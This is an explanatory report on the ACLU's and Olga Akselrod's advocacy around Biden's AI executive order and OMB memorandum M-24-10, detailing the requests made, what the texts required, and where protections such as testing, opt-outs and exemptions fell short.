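# Olga Akselrod and the ACLU on Biden's AI executive order and the OMB memorandum on federal use of AI

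## What did Akselrod and the ACLU want from Biden's AI order, and what did they get?

Olga Akselrod is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US organisation that defends individual rights through lawsuits and lobbying. She is a senior counsel in its Racial Justice Program, where, according to her ACLU biography, she leads the work on algorithmic discrimination in employment and other economic opportunities. She joined in December 2019 after 13 years at the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Much of her writing for the ACLU is about the software employers use to find and screen applicants.

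Several of Akselrod's colleagues also spoke for the ACLU on AI. ReNika Moore directs the Racial Justice Program, and Cody Venzke is a senior policy counsel in the political advocacy department. Patrick Toomey says in *Statement of Patrick Toomey* (2023) that he leads the work on AI and national security. Some of the ACLU's main texts on federal AI policy don't list any of these names as author.

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It cannot put new duties on private companies unless a statute already gives the president that power. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, turns such orders into detailed instructions that agencies must follow. It issued its instructions on agencies' own use of AI as memorandum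 M-24-10.

The ACLU's requests all rest on two legal ideas. Algorithmic discrimination is unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for people of a protected group, caused or aided by an automated system. Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a practice that looks neutral. Suppose an employer's software rejects every applicant with a gap of more than six months in their work history. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it rejects women at a higher rate because they more often leave work to care for relatives. That can be unlawful under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 even if nobody intended it. The employer has to show that the rule is job-related and necessary to the business, and can still lose if it refuses a workable alternative that does less harm. Because software has no intentions to prove, much of the law's power over hiring algorithms comes from disparate impact.

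The Biden administration had already set out these ideas in October 2022, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. OSTP's *AI Bill of Rights* (2025), an archived copy of the Blueprint's web pages, defines algorithmic discrimination to include "unjustified different treatment or impacts" based on race, sex, age, disability and other protected characteristics, so the term covers effects as well as intent. The White House's announcement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), presented the document, which was not binding, as a vision and a guide.

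The main events, up to OMB's final memorandum, ran as follows:

- **3 August 2023:** the ACLU writes to Vice President Kamala Harris about the order the White House is preparing.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs the order.
- **November 2023:** OMB publishes its draft memorandum for comment.
- **December 2023:** the Labor Department holds listening sessions on AI at work, and the ACLU takes part.
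- **1 March 2024:** the National Women's Law Center and the ACLU send the Labor Department joint recommendations.
- **28 March 2024:** OMB issues M-24-10, on the last of the 150 days the order allowed.

### The letter of August 2023

Deirdre Schifeling, the ACLU's national political director, signed the organization's letter to Harris, *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023). The letter lists Akselrod and Venzke at the end as the staff to contact with questions. They probably both worked on it, but it gives the ACLU's position, and no sentence in it can safely be attributed to Akselrod personally.

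Schifeling opened with evidence of harm. Landlords use tenant-screening software that scores applicants from credit files, court records and data brokers' information. Citing a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau report, she said that errors and discrimination in these systems disproportionately affect Black and Latino applicants. Rejected applicants often cannot find out why. In one such case two weeks earlier, a federal court in Connecticut had held a screening company liable for wilfully failing to make it possible to request a report.

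According to the letter, 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use AI or other automated systems to screen job candidates. The figure covers automation of any kind, so it doesn't show how many of these companies use machine learning. The more important point is that even if a developer deletes race and sex from the data, the system can still sort people by race and sex through other details that correlate with them.

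The policing evidence was more concrete. Federal testing had found that facial recognition algorithms produce more false matches for people of color, and the letter cited at least five Black men whom police had wrongly arrested and jailed after a faulty match. The ACLU had much less evidence about intelligence agencies, and its complaint was partly about this lack of information. The agencies were incorporating AI into decisions about surveillance, watchlists and even lethal targeting, and the public knew almost nothing about the systems or their safeguards. This secrecy is a good reason to require disclosure, but it doesn't show that the systems caused particular harms.

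The ACLU's central demand was for the order to turn the principles in the Blueprint and in a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into binding requirements. It wanted consultation, testing before and after deployment, independent audits, notice, privacy protection, human review, and an end to systems that could not be fixed. It wanted these requirements to apply across government, including police and intelligence agencies, and to private uses of AI that affect people's life chances. Schifeling named four tools the White House could use: civil-rights enforcement, guidance and standards, the government's purchasing and spending, and research with more transparency.

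### The requests against the order's text

The ACLU got its central demand, but almost only for the federal government's own AI. Section 10.1(b) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required OMB to set mandatory minimum practices, drawn from the Blueprint and the NIST framework, for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These included public consultation, checks on data quality, work against disparate impact and algorithmic discrimination, notice, continuous monitoring, and human consideration of adverse decisions. The order covered most of the ACLU's own list but left out independent audits and any express duty to retire a system that fails. The words "where appropriate" also gave OMB room to trim the required practices.

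It is hard to say how much of this the ACLU caused, because the overlap between the letter and the order shows agreement more than influence. The ACLU met with the White House, but so did others, and members of Congress had asked OMB in July 2023 to use the NIST framework across agencies.

The ACLU got part of what it wanted on **enforcement**. It wanted every agency that enforces civil-rights law to draw up a plan for pursuing discriminatory AI. In a February 2023 order on racial equity, Biden had told agencies to use their powers against algorithmic discrimination, and in an ACLU statement Moore called that order a major step forward. Six months later, Schifeling complained in a letter that many agencies still had not made this a priority. Section 7.1 of the new order told the Attorney General to support other agencies' enforcement and the Justice Department to convene the heads of federal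 civil-rights offices within 90 days to discuss using their powers. Section 7 does not require anyone to write an enforcement plan. The ACLU had also asked for OMB to revise its 2020 guidance on regulating AI, but section 7 does not tell it to.

The ACLU did better on **guidance**, at least for housing and hiring. Section 7.3 gave the housing department 180 days to explain how tenant screening and targeted housing ads can break the law, and gave the Labor Department a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI hiring. Section 6(b) also required the Labor Department to write best practices for employers generally. But the ACLU had also wanted agencies to set standards for auditing private systems, including a search for less discriminatory alternatives, and the civil-rights section contains no general instruction to do so. The order's definition of "agency" also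 excludes independent regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which police much of the lending and tenant screening the ACLU was worried about. Section 8(a) only encourages these regulators to consider using their powers.

**Purchasing and spending** had a firmer legal basis because a 2020 statute already required OMB to set policy on how agencies acquire and use AI. The minimum practices met the ACLU's request as it applied to agencies' own use of AI. The order was less direct about AI bought from vendors. It required OMB to make recommendations on applying the practices, and later to find a way to bring contracts into line. The ACLU had also asked for the same protections in state and local programmes that receive federal money. Section 7.2 partly met this request by directing the health and agriculture departments to address how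 states use algorithms in public benefits, including appeals to a human reviewer. The section had no equivalent for housing, education or policing programmes.

On **research and transparency**, the order focused on the government's own use of AI. Section 10.1(e) required OMB to give agencies yearly instructions on publishing their uses of AI, including more detail on how they manage the risks. The ACLU had also wanted studies of private companies, and had pointed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) power to do research under Title VII. Section 7 of the order includes no such study.

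The ACLU got the least on policing and intelligence. Section 7.1(b) asked for a report within a year on AI in criminal justice, covering sentencing, bail, police surveillance and predictive policing, with recommended best practices. Josh Boak and Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press wrote in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (2023) that the order appeared simply to ask agencies to review their use of AI in criminal justice, short of the language some activists had sought. That is a little harsh. Section 10.1 exempts national security systems, which section 4.8 left to a separate memorandum, but not ordinary federal law enforcement, so the minimum practices could apply to a federal police agency's use of facial recognition, though not to a city police force's.

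### Reactions to the signing

The ACLU seems to have issued no statement on the day Biden signed the order, and no comment on it by Akselrod from that time has surfaced. The next day, the White House (2023) published a collection of reactions that quotes the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, but not the ACLU or Akselrod.

Moore, who attended the signing, told Boak and O'Brien that the ACLU's aim in its meetings with the White House was "holding the tech industry and tech billionaires accountable" and getting algorithms that serve everybody. She wasn't assessing the order's text in that remark, or giving Akselrod's assessment of it.

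Akselrod gave her clearest signed judgement only after the repeal, in a February 2025 article with Venzke. They called the Biden administration's measures "modest" and described many of its directives as basic, common-sense steps. They credited the administration with critical protections for "at least some" of the government's uses of AI. They were defending the measures against the Trump administration, so they had a reason to stress how undemanding the measures were, but "modest" fits the text of the order well.

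Other civil-rights groups were warmer on the day but had the same reservation about policing. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law welcomed the order for putting several of the Blueprint's principles into effect, but said that harmful uses by law enforcement needed more action. Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future told Common Dreams (2023) that the order had a "gaping hole" on law enforcement and warned that agencies might do the bare minimum.

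Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, criticized the order from the other direction, calling it an "AI red tape wish list" that would stifle new competitors and expand federal power. Axios, which reported his remarks, noted that NetChoice members including Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to industry groups that had welcomed the order. Szabo's objection has some merit for other parts of the order, such as the requirement that leading AI developers share safety test results with the government. It is weak against the civil-rights sections, which give instructions to officials. Those sections mostly gave private employers and landlords advice about laws that already applied to them.

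### What came of the hiring provisions

Hiring is Akselrod's own field, and here the order produced something she did comment on.

*Recommendations for Preventing Bias and Discrimination in Employment*, a joint letter of 1 March 2024 signed by the National Women's Law Center and the ACLU, names Akselrod as the ACLU's contact. It traces bias in hiring from the first advertisement onwards. Facebook's system showed a North Carolina advertisement for truck drivers, meant for everyone, to an audience that was 94 per cent men. LinkedIn disclosed in 2018 that its recruiting tool unfairly ranked men above women. Amazon built a tool in 2014 to look for résumés like those of its successful engineers. Most of those engineers were men, so the tool screened out applicants who had attended women's colleges, and Amazon dropped it when its designers could not fix it. The case for audits and notice is that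 a woman who never sees an advertisement, or whose résumé a program discards, has little chance of discovering the bias herself.

The two groups asked the Labor Department to adopt standards they had helped write in 2022. The standards call for audits before and during use, short disclosures to applicants, a way to opt out, and explanations for rejections. They would also ban tools that judge people by facial movements, tone of voice or personality. In the letter, the groups also asked the department to go beyond the order's assignments by making enforcement against AI-related violations a priority and changing a record-keeping rule for federal contractors so that it counts people whom an advertising algorithm screened out before they could apply.

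Akselrod had already described what a worthwhile audit involves. Three weeks after the signing, she and Marissa Gerchick, an ACLU data scientist, published an article, which does not mention the order, on the audits that a New York City law requires of some hiring tools. They had found only around a dozen audits. Some did not name the tool, and many pooled data from several employers, which can hide one employer's bad results behind the others' good ones. The law did not require audits to cover age or disability. Gerchick and Akselrod wanted independent auditors, data that reflect how the employer actually uses the tool, and published results. They warned that a careless audit can make a discriminatory system look respectable.

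The Labor Department published eight principles on 16 May 2024. Its office for federal contractors had already issued its own AI guidance, according to the National Law Review's *An Oxymoron or a Road Map?*. The department published fuller best practices, *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*, on 16 October. According to the ACLU's summary, they recommend that developers and employers look for risks to civil rights before selling or using a system, and choose another if they cannot reduce the risks enough. They also recommend published impact assessments, notice and recourse for workers, and less electronic monitoring. These recommendations resemble several of the March requests.

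The Department of Labor's best practices for employers using AI were voluntary. Employment lawyers Alice Wang, Brad Kelley and Shane Young describe them as non-binding in *DOL Issues Guidance on AI and Worker Well-Being Best Practices*, and the National Law Review's *DOL Outlines Best Practices for Employers Using AI* (2024) says they lack the force of law.

Akselrod addressed that weakness the next day in the ACLU's press release. She applauded the department and said many employers and developers had been "burying their heads in the sand" about their legal liability for AI tools. She said following the practices could help them avoid violating civil-rights and employment laws that already protect workers.

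Akselrod did not explain the legal mechanics, but the National Women's Law Center and ACLU had explained some of them in March, when they asked the department to remind employers that their obligations continue even if a vendor supplies the tool. Because disparate impact claims don't require intent, an employer can face a claim over software it did not build and effects it did not intend. An employer that tests the tool first has a chance to find a disparity before a rejected applicant brings a claim. Following the practices did not give employers immunity, and Akselrod said only that they "can help".

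## How did the OMB memorandum protect people affected by federal AI, and which parts did the ACLU think well designed?

Federal agencies had to follow M-24-10, whereas employers could ignore the Labor Department's best practices. OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), addressed the memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, to agency heads. It governed agencies' own use of AI, whether they built the system or bought it. It also covered the independent regulators that the order had left out, though it exempted national security systems and excused intelligence agencies from its main safeguards.

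Those safeguards, called the minimum practices, were steps an agency had to take before and while using AI that could affect people's rights or safety. An agency had to have them in place by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system until it did. The draft memorandum had set the deadline at 1 August, but OMB wrote in its reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), that many commenters thought this too soon. An agency could ask for one extension of up to a year, or waive a practice for a particular system.

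### Which AI counted as rights-impacting

AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organization, and if that decision had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- equal opportunities, including in education, housing, insurance, credit and employment
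- access to critical government services, such as healthcare and public housing, or the ability to apply for them

The test is how the agency uses the software. In its reply to comments, OMB contrasted using software to summarize news articles with using it to review applications for veterans' benefits. The software could be the same, but only the second use is likely to affect anyone's rights.

M-24-10 also has an appendix listing 14 categories of use that OMB presumed to be rights-impacting. They include facial recognition and crime forecasting by law enforcement, risk assessments of immigrants, emotion detection, tenant screening, credit scoring, pre-employment screening, decisions about government benefits, and recommendations on child custody. The presumption applied to a listed use if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. A system that wasn't on the list was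 still rights-impacting if it met the memorandum's definition.

Only the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official responsible for its use of AI, could rebut the presumption. The officer had to rely on a documented risk assessment of that system in its context, could not delegate the decision, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also had to publish a yearly summary of these decisions and the reasons for them, as far as the law allowed.

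### The minimum practices, applied to a hiring tool

Suppose an agency wanted to use software in 2024 to rank résumés for its own vacancies. Pre-employment screening was a listed use, so the agency had to follow all the practices unless its Chief AI Officer rebutted the presumption.

The agency first had to write an AI impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data. It had to support the expected benefits with figures, such as weeks saved in filling a post, or with a reasoned case if it could not measure them. It also had to record whom the tool would affect most, how it might fail, where the data came from and how well they represented the people who would apply. If a vendor refused to hand over its training data, the agency had to get an adequate description of them. If the expected benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency should not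 use the tool.

The next step was to test the tool in conditions as close as possible to real use. An agency without access to the vendor's code could run the tool on examples and study the results. For example, it might run the tool on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women and find that it advances 300 of the men and 180 of the women. Women would then advance at a rate of 18 per cent, which is 0.6 times the men's rate of 30 per cent.

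The Chief AI Officer, an oversight board or another suitable office then had to evaluate the system independently by reviewing the impact assessment and the test results. No one directly involved in developing the system could be a reviewer, but reviewers could work for the agency that wanted to use it.

Once the tool was running, the agency had to monitor it for declining performance and for changes in its effect on people's rights. People had to review the risks and repeat the real-world test at least once a year and after any significant modification. If the risks became unacceptable and the agency could not reduce them enough, it had to stop using the tool as soon as practicable.

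The rules on **human oversight** required the agency to identify decisions that the AI was not allowed to make without additional human involvement. For example, the agency might let the tool rank résumés but forbid it to reject anyone. It also had to train its recruiters to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.

These steps all applied to safety-impacting AI as well. Most of the remaining steps applied only to rights-impacting AI, starting with the **check for discrimination**. The agency had to document any use of data about protected characteristics and was advised to check for proxies, meaning information that can stand in for those characteristics. It then had to look for "significant disparities in the model's performance" between demographic groups, such as in accuracy or precision.

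M-24-10 sets no threshold at which a disparity becomes significant. The 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact, and the tool's ratio of 0.6 is well below that.

Selection rates also don't measure how well the tool performs for each group. Suppose experienced recruiters read all 2,000 résumés and judge 250 of the men and 250 of the women qualified. The tool had advanced 225 of those men and 150 of those women, so it found 90 per cent of the qualified men but only 60 per cent of the qualified women. Yet 75 per cent of the men it advanced were qualified (225 of 300), compared with 83 per cent of the women (150 of 180). An agency that looked only at this second comparison could conclude that the tool worked better for women. M-24-10 let the agency choose which measures to use.

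The agency now had to reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that made its treatment of people less equitable. It would look for the cause, perhaps a penalty for gaps in work history, then correct the tool and test it again. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination against a protected group, it had to stop using the tool for its decisions. A ratio of 0.6 did not automatically require the agency to stop, and it had to keep monitoring for discrimination even if the ratio improved.

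The check had a practical weakness, since an agency that does not know its applicants' sex cannot calculate the ratio. Some commenters had warned OMB about legal obstacles to collecting demographic data, and others about the risk to privacy. OMB responded by focusing the requirements on data that agencies could easily get.

The agency also had to consult affected communities and ask for public feedback where appropriate. For a hiring tool, that could mean testing it with applicants who have disabilities, or talking to unions. People's objections did not bind the agency, but if it concluded from the feedback that the tool would do more harm than good, it should not use the tool.

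The memorandum required agencies to describe each safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI system in plain language in their public use case inventories, and to give reasonable and timely notice to the people the system was likely to affect. When the use of rights-impacting AI led to a decision against someone, the agency also had to tell that person and provide a way to contact the agency and information about any right to appeal. The ACLU wanted stronger notice rules than the draft memorandum contained.

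A woman the tool ranked too low for an interview could then **appeal**. Where practicable, the agency had to have a person consider her case in good time and offer a remedy if appropriate. If it could not offer an appeal, it needed some other form of human oversight.

### When a person could opt out

The last practice allowed people to opt out of rights-impacting AI in favour of a human alternative. Agencies had to offer this choice "where practicable" and where it was consistent with the law and government-wide guidance, and they had to make it prominent, readily available and accessible. M-24-10 does not define "practicable", so the strength of the right depended a good deal on the agency's judgement.

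An agency did not have to offer an opt-out if it used the AI function solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. The Chief AI Officer could also waive the opt-out by showing that the human alternative would be less fair, for example because it had a disparate impact, or that offering a choice would cause the agency undue hardship.

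In the draft, OMB (2023) wrote that an opt-out "must exist" where people reasonably expected an alternative, or where the lack of one would meaningfully limit accessibility or cause unwarranted harm. In the final text, OMB used the weaker phrase "especially critical" to describe an opt-out in similar situations.

None of the standing exceptions covers the résumé tool, so an applicant could normally ask to have a recruiter read her application instead. An agency with 50,000 applicants might reply that this is impracticable.

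The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) gave the example of airport travelers, who would "continue to have the ability" to refuse facial recognition by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) without delay or losing their place in line. The TSA already offered that choice, and officials told Government Executive (2024) that the agency's experience was informing the wider policy.

The ACLU asked for standards on opt-outs in its August 2023 letter, but its comments on the draft mention the subject only in a passing quotation about human fallback, in an argument for timely notice. Akselrod gave her views on alternatives to automated checks in an earlier article, *Three Key Problems with the Government's Use of a Flawed Facial Recognition Service* (2022), written with Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst.

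The article is about ID.me, a company the Internal Revenue Service had begun using to verify people who wanted an online account. Its software compared a selfie with an identity document. Anyone it could not verify had to join a video call with a company employee, and some waited hours. At least 27 states had used ID.me for unemployment benefits, and many offered little or no way to apply offline. Stanley and Akselrod argued that people should have a right to deal with government by mail or in person. They wanted these alternatives to be "meaningful", and did not think a single office for a whole state was enough.

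They wrote this two years before M-24-10, so they weren't judging its opt-out rule, but their standard is more demanding. M-24-10 required a human alternative but not an offline one, and an agency might have argued that a video call was enough. An agency that used face matching solely to prevent fraud might not have had to offer an opt-out at all, unless other federal guidance required one.

### What the ACLU praised in the draft

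The ACLU sent OMB comments on the draft memorandum on 5 December 2023. The comments are signed in the organization's name and list Venzke as the contact, so they can't be treated as Akselrod's personal views. The ACLU (2023) asked for many changes but wanted OMB to keep four features.

The ACLU supported the draft's broad definition of rights-impacting AI because agencies were already using AI in many ways, from surveillance to benefits, and the technology was developing quickly. It asked OMB to resist calls to narrow the definition, but OMB narrowed it. In the draft, AI was rights-impacting if its output was "a basis" for a decision, but under the final version the output must be "a principal basis". The draft also covered effects on communities, while the final version covers only decisions about a specific individual or entity. The ACLU's statement on the final memorandum mistakenly describes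 the definition as covering communities.

The OMB memorandum presumed that certain uses of AI affected people's rights unless the agency showed otherwise. The ACLU wanted agencies to have this burden in the most important cases, because an agency might misapply the definition of rights-affecting AI and the people affected would suffer for it. OMB kept the presumptions when it revised the draft memorandum and expanded the list from 11 categories to 14, though it removed some individual uses. In its March 2024 statement, the ACLU called the range of presumed uses "appropriately broad".

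The ACLU also praised the requirement to weigh benefits against harms, test systems in real conditions, and abandon those that were too harmful. In the first of two cases it offered as evidence, an independent analysis found that a lending model charged higher interest rates and fees to borrowers who had attended historically Black colleges or Hispanic-serving institutions. The model grouped colleges by their students' average admission test scores rather than relying on their names. The ACLU thought outside testing had been critical to finding the problem, and that more internal testing might have caught it before launch.

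The second case was a risk score that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The score reflected the likelihood that the county would remove the child from the family within two years, which is different from the likelihood of abuse or neglect. The tool's creators acknowledged this problem. Staff who used the score told researchers that children often entered foster care without any concerns about abuse, and another worker said that some children with real grounds for concern never did. Ethicists who reviewed the tool thought the investigation that followed would make up for the mismatch. This is only partly convincing, because an investigation burdens the family and can't help a child whose case staff never investigate.

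Both cases support testing what a system does in practice, and the Allegheny case also shows why the people who use a tool should have a say in its evaluation. Neither involved a federal agency, so they show how such systems can fail but not how often federal ones did. OMB kept the testing rules and made one stricter. The draft advised agencies not to use a tool if they could not adequately reduce its disparities. The final version required agencies to stop using it, but only if a risk of unlawful discrimination remained.

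Finally, the ACLU praised the draft for covering AI that influences a decision without making it. Its example was a model that gave university students "risk scores" for their chances of academic success. Reporters at The Markup found that the scores correlated with race and some versions of the model used race as a "high-impact predictor". Academic advisers still made the decisions, but the score could shape their first impression of a student.

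OMB's change to the definition matters most here, because a score that an adviser considers along with grades and an interview is "a basis" for the advice but perhaps not "a principal basis". A federal version of the tool would still have been presumed rights-impacting, since predicting students' progress is on the list of presumed uses. But a Chief AI Officer could have tried to rebut the presumption by arguing that the adviser relied mainly on other things.

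### The testing rules and Akselrod's audit criteria

Akselrod and Gerchick listed four criteria for a good test in their article on New York City's hiring audits, *Why Meaningful Algorithm Auditing Is Key to Protecting Civil Rights* (2023). The article does not mention OMB's draft, and neither of them is known to have compared the criteria with the draft.

Their first criterion was that an audit should use measures that show both when a system works and when it fails. M-24-10 required agencies to consider possible failures and compare performance between groups, but an agency could still choose measures that made its tool look good, as the résumé example shows. They also wanted results broken down by group, including by race, sex, age and disability, and by combinations of these. M-24-10 required comparisons between demographic groups but did not mention combinations, so a tool that treated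 Black women badly might have passed separate checks for race and sex.

M-24-10 did best on the criterion that data should reflect how an organization actually uses the system. Gerchick and Akselrod had criticized the New York audits for using pooled data and for failing to examine whether the tools worked as advertised. The memorandum required a federal agency to test a tool under conditions like the agency's own and show that it would deliver its expected benefits.

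Gerchick and Akselrod wanted auditors who were independent of both the organization that built the system and the one that used it. But M-24-10 excluded only people directly involved in development, so an agency could review its own tool. They also wanted the public to have easy access to audits, but M-24-10 did not generally require agencies to publish their impact assessments or test results.

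## Where did the ACLU find the memorandum too weak?

In an ACLU statement on the day OMB issued M-24-10, Cody Venzke called the memorandum "an important step, but only a step" in protecting people from abuses of AI, and said that harmful uses by national security agencies and state governments remained "largely unchecked". In the unsigned part of the statement, the ACLU added that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections, though none of these judgements is Akselrod's own.

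The ACLU had already made most of these complaints in *Request for Comments* (2023), its December letter to OMB on the draft. OMB granted several of the ACLU's requests at least in part, though the March statement could leave the impression that it had turned down nearly everything the ACLU asked for. On a few points, the final memorandum was further from the ACLU's position than the draft had been.

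### Intelligence agencies

The draft had two overlapping exemptions. It did not apply to AI that was part of a national security system, which the law defines roughly as one used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. It also excused the intelligence agencies, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the intelligence branches of the FBI and Homeland Security, from the minimum practices and the public inventory for all their AI. Young only encouraged these agencies to follow the practices.

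The exemption for intelligence agencies covers some software that the exemption for national security systems doesn't. Federal law generally doesn't treat ordinary personnel software, such as an unclassified program that ranks résumés, as a national security system. But the CIA could still have used such a program without the testing that the Labor Department would have had to do.

The ACLU wanted the practices to apply to these agencies wherever possible, with changes only for specific uses where national security strictly required them. Young had written in the draft that other policies already governed national security systems, and the ACLU called that "a significant overstatement". The intelligence agencies had six high-level principles, and the Defense Department had a toolkit that its staff did not have to use. A day later Toomey told a Senate forum that nondiscrimination, equal protection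 and due process should be central to government AI, including in intelligence and defense.

The ACLU also argued that the law didn't require such a broad exemption. It accepted that Biden's order exempted national security systems, but pointed out that the order didn't exempt whole agencies. The Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law that OMB partly relied on, generally excludes intelligence agencies, but the ACLU noted that the Act doesn't expressly exempt them from the minimum practices. OMB could therefore have applied the practices to intelligence agencies' AI outside national security systems, as it already did for the Defense Department.

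OMB kept both exemptions. It correctly replied that the order left it no choice about national security systems. It also said that none of the Act's requirements or powers apply to the intelligence agencies, but this answer is weaker because OMB had other powers. When a commenter doubted that it could make agencies stop using AI, OMB cited the AI in Government Act of 2020 and its long-standing authority over agencies' information technology. M-24-10 quotes the 2020 Act's definition of "agency" in a footnote, and that definition covers almost the whole executive branch, with no exception for intelligence agencies. OMB didn't explain why these powers would not extend to the CIA's hiring software. The ACLU seems to have been right on this narrow point, but most of what worried it, such as surveillance and lethal targeting, probably runs on national security systems, which OMB had to exempt.

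As a fallback, the ACLU asked that agencies identify the systems they treated as national security systems and give their reasons, in case they used the label to shield ordinary policing or immigration work. OMB answered that the law limits the label's use and that agencies do not apply it lightly. M-24-10 requires no such list, so outsiders have to trust agencies to use the label properly.

OMB's best reply was that the order's separate national security memorandum would set its own risk-management practices. The ACLU objected that the order's instructions for that memorandum were vaguer than OMB's draft and did not guarantee meaningful protections. President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 24 October, seven months after M-24-10. Just Security described it, together with its fact sheet, as the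 first comprehensive strategy for governing AI in national security systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) reports that its three objectives included using AI for national security with safeguards in place and having the United States lead in developing AI. Miller and Lennett (2024), in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy*, quote its aim to "galvanize" the government's adoption of the technology. The memorandum answers the complaint that nothing was coming, but it doesn't help with the CIA's hiring software, which fell outside M-24-10 for a different reason.

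### Sensitive police information

The draft let agencies leave "sensitive law enforcement" information out of their public inventories and delay telling people about AI used in an active investigation. The ACLU worried about these exceptions "swallowing the rule". It asked OMB to stress that the memorandum applied to police and immigration agencies, and to explain what counted as sensitive.

The ACLU had some evidence that federal police needed oversight. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had reviewed seven law enforcement agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. All seven had at first used facial recognition without requiring staff to be trained in it. Four had no civil rights policy or guidance specific to the technology.

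OMB kept the exceptions and did not define "sensitive". It replied that existing laws already limit what agencies may publish about police work. But Young added a useful requirement to M-24-10 that agencies publish totals for covered uses they left out of their inventories. They had to include how many of those uses affected rights or safety, and whether those complied with the minimum practices. In the draft, only the Defense Department had to report such totals, and only to OMB.

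The exception for sensitive information was also narrower than the ACLU's March statement suggests. A federal police agency could keep the details of a facial recognition system secret, but it still had to test the system for errors and discrimination unless it obtained a waiver. Nobody outside the government, however, could check whether the testing was adequate.

### State programs that run on federal money

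The draft applied to federal agencies but not to the states, cities and housing authorities that they fund. The ACLU thought this left out some of the most dangerous uses. It said, for example, that federal housing grants had helped pay for cameras in Scott County, Virginia, that used facial recognition to scan passers-by for people barred from public housing. Justice Department grants helped local police buy surveillance technology, and some police forces had used Covid relief money for it.

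The ACLU suggested several ways OMB could extend the rules to federally funded programs. Chief AI Officers could survey how these programs used AI, issue guidance, and look for existing powers to regulate it. OMB could also name programs that should follow the memorandum.

OMB did not require any of this. It replied that grants were outside the memorandum's scope because the order and the two AI statutes were about agencies' own use of AI. In a footnote to M-24-10, it encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when choosing criteria for grants. The draft did not include this encouragement.

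OMB had a good reason to avoid a blanket rule, because an agency usually needs authority from Congress to attach a new condition to a grant, and that authority varies by program. This reason applies less to a survey, which would have imposed no conditions and would have shown where the worst systems were.

### Spreadsheets and score sheets

The ACLU wanted OMB to state clearly that the memorandum covered tools derived from statistical modelling. Many of the programs that decide who gets benefits or goes free are very simple, whereas people tend to picture AI as something sophisticated.

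The draft took its definition of AI from a 2018 statute and added four notes on how to read it. One excluded systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Another described a system's technical complexity as irrelevant to whether it counted as AI. The ACLU found that note unclear and asked OMB to say so explicitly if it meant that no system was too simple to count as AI.

OMB did almost exactly that. According to M-24-10, "no system should be considered too simple to qualify" for lack of technical complexity. But OMB kept the exclusion for human-defined rules and did not mention statistical modelling.

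Two one-page forms could both give a prisoner four points for a past escape and two for being under 25, with the points on one chosen by a committee and the points on the other produced by a statistical model fitted to past prisoners' records. M-24-10 covers the form based on the model but probably not the committee's, even though a prisoner gets the same score from both. It likewise covers some of the ACLU's three cases but probably not others.

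Idaho used an automated system to set the Medicaid benefits of disabled people. Ritchie Eppink, a lawyer with the ACLU of Idaho, which won a court case over the system, gave a detailed account of it to a Senate committee in May 2023. He said the state introduced the system without notice, and it cut some people's benefits by more than 30 per cent without explanation. The state and its contractor called the method a trade secret. After winning the case, the ACLU of Idaho learned that the system was a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet that did its calculations in hidden cells. State officials could not explain its results. Staff had "just brainstormed" the underlying model and never validated or audited it.

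M-24-10 would also have helped least in this case. If staff had made up the formulas themselves, the spreadsheet probably followed human-defined rules and wasn't AI under the memorandum. Even if it was AI, the minimum practices would not have applied because a state ran it.

PATTERN is the Justice Department's risk assessment for people in federal prisons. It informs decisions about which programs they join and when they are released. Staff can work out a person's score on paper by adding whole numbers for about a dozen facts about them. But its developers used machine learning to build it, so its rules aren't only human-defined. M-24-10 probably covers PATTERN, and OMB's list of uses presumed to affect rights includes predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes. Without the sentence the ACLU asked for, an official could more easily have argued that a paper form can't be AI.

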